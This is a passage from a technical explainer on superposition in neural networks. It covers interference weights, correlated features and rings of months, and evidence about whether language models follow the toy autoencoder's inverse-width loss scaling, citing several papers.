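| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Training with squared error leaves some features with very short directions. A readout has to amplify these features to recover them, which also amplifies the interference. Both the fourth-power networks and the untrained ones are almost exactly at the minimum. The recovery limit is better evidence that training helped, because the fourth-power networks do better than the untrained ones on it at every width.

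Before training the networks of width 400, Borobia and colleagues extrapolated the limit from the three smaller widths and recorded a prediction of 10.79. They measured 10.51, which is 2.6 per cent lower. Recording the prediction in advance was good practice, but a prediction from a two-parameter curve fitted to three points tests little more than whether growth is regular. In the same data, the trained networks' lead over untrained ones shrank from 42 per cent at width 50 to 18 per cent at width 400. That could reflect a real ceiling or just the fixed number of training steps.

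The fourth-power networks are still not better at the task in general. At width 50, their mean squared error was 0.00119, compared with 0.00083 for the networks trained on squared error.

Neither loss is next-token cross-entropy, and no experiment in this series used it. Cross-entropy resembles a weighted squared error only while errors in the logits are small. For large errors it can behave more like a high power. If the right token's logit is 15 higher than those of 50,000 other tokens, raising one of the others by 15 adds about 0.69 to the loss. Spreading the same total squared error evenly over all the others, raising half and lowering half, adds about 0.00003. In confident predictions, cross-entropy therefore penalises one large error much more than many small ones, as the fourth power does. This example concerns errors in the logits, though, not in a middle layer. It is still an open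 question whether next-token training leads a feedforward layer to share its neurons or to drop functions, and neither toy can settle it.

### Interference weights

Storage does constrain computation in one respect. If two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features are mixed together too. In the earlier example, the feature for texts about the sea raised the logit of "are" only because it overlapped with the feature for plural subjects. Someone tracing the model's weights from features to tokens would find a connection from the sea feature to "are" that serves no purpose.

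Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They reinterpret the toy autoencoder as a very simple circuit meant to connect each feature only to itself. The effective connections are the entries of WᵀW. On the shopping board, five of these are useful, and the other 20, such as the 0.31 from milk to bread, are interference.

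The toy model had 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, in 20 dimensions. That gives 100 useful connections and 9,900 others. To tell them apart without assuming in advance which were useful, the researchers removed each connection in turn and measured how much the loss changed. An alternative definition of a useful connection compares its weight with the one it would have in an ideal network that didn't need to compress its features. The two definitions don't always agree.

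The comparison with a real model uses the one-layer transformer in which Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had found features with an SAE. Each feature affects the logits through the feedforward layer's output and the residual stream, where features overlap, so interference should appear in the feature-to-logit weights as well. The histogram of the toy model's weights resembled the one for a feature that responds to Hebrew text, but the two were compared only by eye. They also show different things, since the toy model's histogram pools all its features and marks weights by their effect on the loss, while the transformer's covers one feature and marks tokens by whether they fit that feature's interpretation.

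A second comparison used two toy models trained from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing two transformers. Comparing two networks is more informative than the histogram because interference depends on how each network happened to arrange its features, whereas a connection that helps prediction should appear in both.

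The simple toy failed to reproduce an important pattern in the transformer, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful and spurious weights of similar size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap only with a more elaborate toy, which approximated a random block-structured circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and they say it was tricky to find settings that worked. A toy adjusted to match the real model shows that superposition could produce the pattern, but not that it did. They ask readers to treat the findings with low confidence.

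Removing connections one at a time would be a more direct test in a transformer. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them, which is too many to check. Olah and colleagues think a small sample could be tested.

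## What happens when features occur together?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that features occur independently, but words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. This changes how much error an overlap causes, because interference from one active feature may now correctly indicate that another is present.

### Correlated features in the original toy

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence between features. In a correlated set, all the features switched on together, each with its own random strength. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be on at a time.

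When a network represented two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, it placed the features in each pair at right angles. Features in a pair are always active together, so any overlap between them would distort the reconstruction every time they appear. Features from different pairs are rarely active together, so they can share a line with little error. Anticorrelated features pointed in opposite directions, which adds no error if they are never active at once. A larger network with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions made the features within each set nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between the sets.

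When three correlated pairs had to share two dimensions, the partners sat side by side in a hexagon, an arrangement that six independent features don't form. As the features became active more often, partners began to collapse onto a single direction that represented only their combined strength. No pair collapsed while features were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, and all three had collapsed by about 25 per cent.

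The single direction that the two features collapse into is their first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions with the most variation and discards the rest. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition trade off against each other, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

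### A positive overlap that lowers the loss

The ruler from the earlier example shows where the trade-off lies. Suppose milk and coffee matter equally and each still runs short with probability p, but when one is short, the other is now short with probability q.

If the two items push the pin in opposite directions, the earlier cost of p²/3 becomes pq/3, because both are short with probability pq. If they push it the same way, with weights of 1/√2, each reading is the average of the two shortages and is wrong by half their difference. The cost is then

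½ E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = p/3 − pq/4

which is lower than pq/3 whenever q is above 4/7. For independent items, q equals p, and this is the threshold found earlier for the "confused feature". It looked like a condition on how common the features are, but it is really a condition on how often they coincide, and rare features can meet it too. The table divides each loss by p, for items that run short 1 per cent of the time.

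| Chance that the other item is short too (q) | Opposite directions | Same direction | Coffee dropped, average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.003 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.331 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.331 |

The 0.083 in the last row remains because the two amounts still differ. If the two items are always either both fully in stock or both fully out, the shared direction gives an exact reading of 1 for each. Half of each reading comes from the item itself and half from its overlap with the other.

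The household could instead represent both items exactly on the round board with two perpendicular arrows of length 1. But the squared lengths of these arrows add up to 2, while those of the overlapping arrows add up to 1, so weight decay favours the overlap even when there is room to avoid it. The drawback of the overlap is that if only milk ran out, both items would read ½.

### An autoencoder for real word lists

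Prieto and colleagues call this helpful kind of overlap constructive interference, and looked for it in an autoencoder trained on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each input is a list of ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the 2022 toy autoencoder, with the same ReLU and squared error, on about 1.6 million of these lists.

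Superposition can be divided into linear and non-linear kinds. A feature is in linear superposition if a decoder without a ReLU can recover it to within a stated tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if recovering it that accurately requires a decoder with some nonlinearity. Without a ReLU, a model can represent at most one independent feature per dimension. Correlated features can exceed this limit because n of them can contain fewer than n independent pieces of information.

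To see how, write the reading of feature i before the bias and the ReLU as

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where fᵢ is the feature's value, measured from its average, and wᵢ is its direction at full length. The sum is the interference. Suppose the data vary along only m directions. PCA then reconstructs them perfectly in m dimensions, so the whole expression equals fᵢ and the interference must be

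(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

When features occur together, interference from the other features can help the model reconstruct a feature. This helpful interference is proportional to the feature's own value and makes up for the feature's vector being shorter than length one. Real text varies along more than m directions, where m is the number of hidden dimensions, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of it.

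Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. In the PCA solution the sum is only m, the number of hidden dimensions, so a narrow network trained with weight decay should lean towards that solution. The count of stored features used in 2022 is this same sum, so it would be m for such a network no matter how many words could be read from it.

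Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 invented features arranged in a cycle, like months, where neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as PCA does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, the pattern also seen with independent features. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

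### Clusters, months and the Beatles

On the Wikipedia lists, a network of width 200 clustered words by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. At width 800 the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps judged by eye, although three mapping methods gave similar clusters. Words that the network reconstructed badly (with an R² below 0.3) also clustered, so a word can be placed near related words even when the network keeps little information about whether that word appeared.

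In the data, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the 12 month columns alone puts the months in calendar order around a ring. A network of width 1,000 learned directions for the months with the same shape. No two of these directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Days of the week formed a similar ring in a second collection of web text.

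The network's reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depends on both constructive interference and the suppression of false readings. The network hardly reconstructs the word when it appears alone. On real lists its R² is above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames raise the network's output for it. The other words brought that output closer to the correct value in 81 per cent of the validation lists that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output low.

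At width 800, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, which requires the ReLU. The linear group is smaller than the number of dimensions, so constructive interference alone doesn't explain how this network represented over 4,500 words in 800 dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues found that the length of the lists also matters. When the lists cover longer stretches of text, fewer principal components capture 95 per cent of the variation, and a linear decoder reproduces more of the network's output. Twenty paragraphs is a long window, and a shorter one would have allowed less constructive interference.

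### Clusters and circles in language models

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a language model cluster too. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 SAE features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch of text. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, and code and mathematics features formed a distinct region. The match between groups and directions was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. This rules out chance but doesn't measure how strong the clustering is, and the SAE may have created some of it.

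*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find features that need more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position in a plane. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is penalized for using several features at once, so it tends to cover the plane with many similar directions, each for a small part of it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar SAE directions and looked for groups whose activations no rotation could split into independent parts or parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 they found rings for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found rings for days and months.

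"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use their ring-shaped representations of weekdays to do arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the paper moved the starting day's representation to another day's place on the ring and replaced everything else in that vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the rings too, though it can't do this arithmetic. It answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

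Even a model that can add months may not do it by moving round the ring that represents them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August. The ring identifies the starting month, but the addition takes place elsewhere. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, and later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time and never gave a month.

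The weekday ring also does not seem to be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation slightly towards Sunday, as if the ring encoded the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports shifts of at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the ring changed it by one to two hours. These results fit the bag-of-words account, which treats the days as seven separate words with no values in between.

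Other curved representations do carry a quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, and uses this count to determine where to break the line. Prieto and colleagues call the variables behind such shapes value-coding features, and show that the shapes can form without correlated inputs. They trained a small network to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe then recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from their vectors with an R² of 0.98. Finding a ring or a map therefore doesn't by itself show that superposition produced it.

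### Data or loss?

Prieto and colleagues kept the toy autoencoder's architecture and squared error, changed the data, and got clusters and rings. These had looked like evidence that the toy autoencoder was a poor model of transformers, but that part of the mismatch came from unrealistic data, not from the reconstruction loss. The word lists differ from the original data in several ways at once, since some words are far more common than others and every value is 0 or 1. The test with 12 invented features is better controlled, and it shows that correlation is enough to produce the ring (a later section covers how to change one assumption at a time).

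Transformers may form their rings for a different reason. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ring of months without an autoencoder. It starts from word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The inner product of two vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. For months, this depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table of values for all pairs almost unchanged. The main patterns in any table with this symmetry are waves. The slowest sine and cosine waves place the months on a circle, and faster ones add ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries,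 including one between musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

The ring remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months preserve the ring.

The two accounts differ on how width affects the ring. In the autoencoder, the ring exists because there are too few dimensions to give each feature its own. When Prieto and colleagues widened their network, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with one another, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered shape up to larger widths. In the word embeddings, the ring is part of the structure the vectors have to reproduce, so extra width doesn't remove it.

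Next-token prediction resembles the second case, at least at the output layer. "Colour" and "color" seldom appear on the same page. A reconstruction loss pushes their vectors apart once there are enough dimensions, because the network has to reconstruct which one was present. Under next-token training, the two words follow nearly the same contexts, and the theory of Zhao and colleagues described earlier predicts that their unembedding rows overlap heavily even when there are as many dimensions as tokens. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for networks that memorized which points of a graph are neighbours. Even without a limit on rank, the learned vectors also reflected distances between points that never appeared together in training. The paper traces this to cross-entropy training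 in a two-layer model, but leaves the cause open for deep ones.

A bag of words also discards word order, and every word the network must output is already in its input. Prieto and colleagues did train a small transformer, which also developed clusters and a ring of months, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far. That is still reconstruction, so it can't show which features a model keeps when its only target is the next word.

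Next-token training can also lead a transformer to represent dependent processes separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports experiments in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes, and in one version each process depended on the ones before it. Transformers trained on next-token cross-entropy, without weight decay, still tracked the processes separately. In a further test, some tokens were replaced at random, which creates dependencies between the processes that separate tracking can't fully capture. Within a few hundred steps, the networks' representations still settled into about 10 dimensions, the number that separate tracking needs. With heavier noise, they expanded into more dimensions, but only later in training.

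## Do language models show the toy model's scaling exponent?

The loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as one version of the toy autoencoder predicts. Liu and colleagues built that version and compared it with four families of language models. They found a width exponent of 0.91 in the language models, close to the toy's value of about 1. No other result from the toy has such close quantitative support in transformers. It is less clear that superposition causes the match, because other mechanisms can produce the same exponent and one of the paper's two main measurements would have given nearly the same result in untrained models.

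### A toy model with common and rare features

Liu and colleagues' toy model has 1,000 features in most experiments and 10,240 in the largest, with widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature is active per input, and its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In most experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes frequency fall more steeply with rank. With α = 1, the most common feature occurs twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, which is roughly how word frequencies behave (Zipf's law).

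Elhage and colleagues had varied the amount of superposition by changing the data. Liu and colleagues kept the data fixed and used weight decay instead. Weight decay shrinks every feature's vector at each training step, so a feature stays represented only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. They also used a "weight growth" term, which pushes every vector towards length 1. With enough decay, the model represents only about m features, which they call weak superposition. With growth, it represents nearly all n features, which they call strong superposition.

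In the weak regime, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. The average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 is 4/3, so if the network stores the m most common features perfectly, the loss is

L = (4/3) Σᵢ₎ₘ pᵢ, summing over ranks i above m

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i. If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, this sum falls as 1/m^(α−1). The exponent therefore comes straight from the data. When the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

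In the strong regime, the network drops nothing and the loss comes from overlaps. In the largest toy models, the loss exponent was close to 1 for three frequency patterns: 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they fell as a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Raising the activation density E raised the loss roughly in proportion but did not change the exponent.

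### Why squared overlaps fall as 1/m

The exponent of 1 has a geometric explanation. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and consider again the matrix F = WWᵀ, which combines all the directions. It has m eigenvalues, and they add up to n, the total of the squared lengths. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. When m numbers have a fixed total, their squares have the smallest sum if the numbers are all equal, so the squared overlaps add up to at least

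m × (n/m)² = n²/m

Subtracting the n self-overlaps and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining terms gives the lowest possible average:

average squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, and it is the theoretical minimum for interference used in earlier sections. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves it. For example, 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must have an average squared overlap of at least 0.00098, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.03.

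Under squared error, these squared overlaps translate directly into loss, and under cross-entropy they do so approximately, given the conditions worked out earlier. The argument for L ∝ 1/m therefore requires only that the squared overlaps stay within a fixed factor of the bound as the width grows, even if they never reach it.

### When frequencies fall steeply

The exponent stopped being 1 when Liu and colleagues made the frequencies fall steeply. Their fitted exponents roughly followed the rule

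exponent ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The second term comes from a limit on how many directions can all be nearly perpendicular. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can be arranged so that every pair overlaps equally. In the toy models, about m²/2 of the more common features had vectors longer than 1 and overlaps close to the Welch bound. The remaining, rarer features crowded together, with overlaps that in the worst case hardly shrank as the width grew. The total frequency of the features ranked below m²/2 falls as 1/(m²)^(α−1), which gives an exponent of 2(α − 1).

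| Frequency exponent α | Weak superposition: exponent | Loss removed by doubling the width | Strong superposition: exponent | Loss removed by doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 46% | 1.8 | 71% |

The "max" in this rule is odd. If the loss is the sum of a 1/m term and a term that falls more slowly, the slower one should eventually dominate, so the exponent should be the smaller of the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that training determines which group of features dominates the loss, favouring the common ones as α rises. But they haven't solved the model, and they describe the rule as an observation.

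The rule also fit less well at widths m from 50 to 150 with n = 1,000 features, where m²/2 always exceeds n. The exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5, but above that it rose more slowly than 2(α − 1). If tokens are their features, language models also have m²/2 greater than n. For example, a width of 768 gives an m²/2 of about 295,000, several times a vocabulary of 50,000. The comparison that follows uses only the flat part of the rule, where the exponent is 1.

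### Four families of language models

Liu and colleagues examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. Token frequencies gave an α close to 1 for all four tokenizers and all four text datasets they tried. Because every token had a nonzero row, they classified the models as being in strong superposition, where the rule predicts an exponent of 1.

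They then made two measurements. After scaling every row to length 1, they computed the overlap of every pair, and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. For the second measurement, they evaluated each model's loss on the four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + constant

with one coefficient C and one exponent a for all the models, and a separate constant for each combination of family and text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

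The width exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, is calculated from existing results. The loss of those models falls with the number of parameters N with an exponent of 0.35 ± 0.02, and N grows with width as m^2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. This exponent and the earlier one are each below the toy model's value of 1 by about twice their stated uncertainty, which is a small difference given that the toy model has no transformer layers.

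Qwen2.5, from 2024, is the newest of the four families, and nobody seems to have published the overlap measurement for a later one. The loss has been studied more. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) fitted an inverse-width term to Pythia and Chinchilla and found both consistent with it. For Farseer, a 2025 family, it fitted only a combined term for the number of parameters, with the exponent of 1/3 that its theory predicts, and this also agreed with the data. Liu and Gore both worked on the original paper, so this is a useful extension but not an independent replication. They also fixed the exponents at their theoretical values in these fits, so the results show that a width exponent of 1 is compatible with the data, but not that it fits better than other values.

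### Tokens as features

The case for strong superposition depends on the α measured for tokens. With α = 1 and 50,000 features, weak superposition predicts that doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 removes only about 18 per cent of the width-dependent loss. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 per cent, much closer to the 50 per cent that strong superposition predicts. If tokens are the right features, weak superposition is therefore a poor fit.

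But a language model also represents syntax, topics, facts and much else, and nobody knows how often most of those features occur. If the features that limit the loss had an α of 1.9, weak superposition would predict an exponent of 0.9, which would match the fitted value just as well. The exponent can therefore distinguish the two regimes only if token frequencies are a good guide to feature frequencies. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what makes the whole network's loss scale.

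It is also unclear why language models would be in strong superposition. The toy model needed weight growth to get there reliably, and large toy models with a weight decay of 0.1 ended up in weak superposition. Language models use no weight growth, and Pythia's developers even used strong weight decay. Liu and colleagues say they did not study the reasons, but they mention two that may be right. The softmax favors nonzero rows even for unimportant tokens, and m²/2 exceeds the vocabulary size. Weight decay, which controls superposition in the toy model, doesn't yet explain why language models have it.

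### Width and depth grow together

Wider language models usually have more layers too. The number of parameters N is about 12m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers, so if N grows as m^2.52, depth grows roughly as the square root of width. In the largest models of the four open families, N grows more like m³, so depth grows roughly in proportion to width. A loss term inversely proportional to depth would then look the same as one inversely proportional to width.

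Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that developers choose model shapes close to the best one for a given number of parameters. At the best shape, they say, the losses from limited width and limited depth should be balanced, so the two should fall at similar rates. The argument is reasonable but assumes that the unknown depth term is well-behaved.

Liu and Gore tried to separate the two by fitting

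L = cₘ/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

to models trained for long enough. The inverse-depth term comes from a separate theory in which many similar layers average out one another's errors. For Pythia they had only six usable models for three coefficients, and they say that the evidence on width and depth is weaker than the evidence on training time. Chinchilla covers more combinations of width and depth, and the fit there is better supported. Farseer's width and depth grow in strict proportion, so it can't separate them at all.

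If both terms are real, they would explain why the measured exponents are slightly below 1. At the best shape, the formula puts two thirds of this loss in the width term and one third in the depth term. If depth grows only as m^0.52, as in Chinchilla, the combined loss falls with an apparent width exponent of about

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.52)/3 = 0.84

compared with the inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. If depth grows in proportion to width, the apparent exponent is 1. So the numbers hang together, but what they support is a two-part formula in which superposition accounts for one part.

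*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by varying width and depth independently. It covers 152 configurations of small transformers, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, and compares different shapes at each of twelve parameter budgets. The depth that gave the lowest loss grew as the 0.46 power of the budget. If loss fell with the same exponent in width and depth, that depth would grow as the 0.33 power. Taken at face value, 0.46 implies that the width exponent is about 1.7 times the depth exponent, so a width exponent of 1 would mean a depth exponent of about 0.6.

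This result doesn't refute the inverse-width law, which is supposed to hold only for large, well-trained models. The models tested were small and read text one byte at a time, so they had only 256 possible tokens and far less crowding at the output than models with a normal vocabulary. Still, the argument needs experiments like this one, and the result doesn't match the simplest version of the formula.

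### The constant in the fit

No language model's loss falls to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Finding an exponent requires estimating the loss that would remain at unlimited width and subtracting it from the measured loss, and small errors in that estimate change the exponent a lot.

Suppose a model family's true loss at width m is 2 + 500/m, so its exponent is exactly 1, and someone measures the loss at widths from 512 to 4,096. If they estimate the constant term as 1.95 instead of 2, they get an average exponent of 0.86 over that range. If they estimate it as 2.05, they get 1.23. An error of 0.05 is enough to make an exponent that matches the toy model's look different, or a different one look like a match. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving the constant out can easily make an exponent look less than half its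 true size.

Liu and colleagues fit 18 parameters, made up of 16 constants, plus one coefficient and one exponent that all the model families share. The sharing limits how much of the variation in loss the constants can absorb. But it is also an assumption, which they justify by plotting the loss against 1/m, where the lines for different families and texts seem to have the same slope. The stated uncertainty of 0.04 doesn't cover the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

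### Exponents from the statistics of text

In the main rival account, the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of skills or patterns in the data do. A model learns the common ones first, and the rarer ones it hasn't yet learned make up the remaining loss. The toy model's weak regime is a version of this account.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give the most precise version of this idea, but for scaling with the amount of training data rather than width. They start from two measurements of the text. The correlation between tokens k positions apart falls as k^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token given the previous k tokens falls towards its limit as k^(−γ).

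A training set of P tokens contains sampling noise of about 1/√P, and correlations weaker than that are undetectable. The model can therefore make use of context only up to a distance k* at which

(k*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), so that k* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Beyond that distance the model gains nothing from the context, so the excess loss falls as (k*)^(−γ), which is P^(−γ/(2β)). If β were 1, for example, four times as much data would double the usable context. With the γ of 0.325 measured for a collection of children's stories, this would cut the excess loss by 20 per cent.

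This formula needs no fitting to the loss curve, so it meets a stricter standard than the width argument does. Its predicted exponents closely matched those of the GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on the children's stories and on Wikipedia text. The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within their reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

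The two accounts could both be true, because Cagnetta and colleagues study the case in which data is the only limit, while the superposition argument concerns the loss that remains after long training. They disagree more about what to expect on new data. On the data-based view, a different kind of text should give a different exponent, while Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay fixed. Liu and Gore suggest that the data-based predictions describe an early stage of training, when the model's output probabilities are still fairly flat.

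Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for the number of parameters and 0.75 for the amount of data. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not contain one.

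They also trained two-layer transformers on text of decreasing complexity, from real language down to sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler. Depth was fixed, so it can't explain the change. The exponent is for parameter count rather than width, and converting between them depends on how many of the parameters are in the embeddings. Even so, if the width exponent were the same for all data, we would not expect the parameter exponent to change with the text.

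### What random directions show

The overlap measurement has a different problem, because an untrained unembedding matrix with random rows would also show the 1/m pattern that Liu and colleagues found in trained ones. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, and so does the squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions. Training has very little room to reduce this average. With 50,000 rows, random directions exceed the Welch bound by only 1 per cent at width 512, 2 per cent at width 1,024 and 9 per cent at width 4,096.

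Liu and colleagues compared their toy models with random directions. Among the well-separated features, the sizes of the overlaps usually varied much less than they would by chance, so training had arranged the directions, at least when the frequencies weren't too uneven. For the language models, they report the mean squared overlap, which can't show whether the overlaps vary less than chance would produce.

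Borobia and colleagues show why closeness to the bound means so little. Under the best linear readout, the distance from the minimum depends on one property, the leverage of each feature:

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Φ is the matrix with all the directions as its columns. A feature has low leverage if the other features can easily reproduce its direction. The leverages add up to m, and interference is at its minimum exactly when they are all equal. Random directions have nearly equal leverages without any training, so their interference is 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the minimum.

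Even a useless arrangement of features can reach the minimum average squared overlap. Suppose 2,000 features share 1,000 perpendicular directions, two to each. No decoder could tell which feature in a pair was active. But each feature has an overlap of 1 with the other feature in its pair and 0 with the rest, so the average squared overlap is 1/1,999, which is exactly the Welch bound.

The 40 published matrices in their study, by contrast, had values 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum. The paper's introduction describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders, but its abstract and itemized results show that 16 are output matrices from the feedforward layers of one hybrid model. None of the 40 is an unembedding matrix, so the results are a reason for caution about the overlap argument but don't test it directly.

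Among the SAEs, the ratio varied more with the layer than with the number of features. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer sampled. In Pythia-160m, it was 1.067 with 5 features per dimension and 1.073 with 85.

The comparison with a randomly initialized copy uses only one small model, SmolLM2-135M, and an SAE's unused directions also affect the ratio. But across the ten layers, the trained model's SAEs had ratios of 1.011 to 1.135, against 1.004 to 1.007 for the copy, which is evidence against the idea that training packs features as efficiently as possible.

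A mean squared overlap near 1/m is therefore no evidence that a language model has learned to pack its tokens well. It does rule out severe clumping, because an average overlap of 0.1 between rows would keep the mean squared overlap at 0.01 or higher at every width, and the 1/m pattern would disappear. Noisy data would hide milder clumping. An average overlap of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the mean square, which is a tenth of 1/m at a width of 1,000. Yet in the earlier cross-entropy example, an average overlap of that size added more to the loss than all the width-dependent interference did.

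This objection doesn't affect the loss exponent, because the loss of untrained models doesn't fall with width, even though they have the same overlaps as trained ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their loss stays near ln 50,000, or about 10.8, at any width. The objection doesn't affect the geometric argument either, since that argument needs overlaps to shrink as 1/m and random ones do.

The measured exponent of 0.91 can't distinguish superposition from other explanations. Liu and colleagues note that earlier theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, by averaging independent errors over more units. They argue that those theories apply mainly to networks that are large relative to their task or data, whereas a language model has far more to represent than it has dimensions. That is a good reason to prefer their explanation, but it rests on their view of language models rather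 than on the exponent.

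## Should the toy model's sharp transitions appear in language models?

A language model's overall loss probably shouldn't show the toy model's sharp transitions, although individual features may still appear or disappear abruptly. Researchers use "phase change" for three events. The best arrangement of features can jump as sparsity varies, as when a second feature goes from being ignored to sharing a dimension with the first. A network's width can pass a threshold beyond which it represents every feature. During training, the loss can stay level and then suddenly drop.

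Each kind of sharp transition needs its own test. Researchers cannot easily change how sparse the features of natural text are, but they can compare models of different widths and examine checkpoints saved during training.

### A threshold in width

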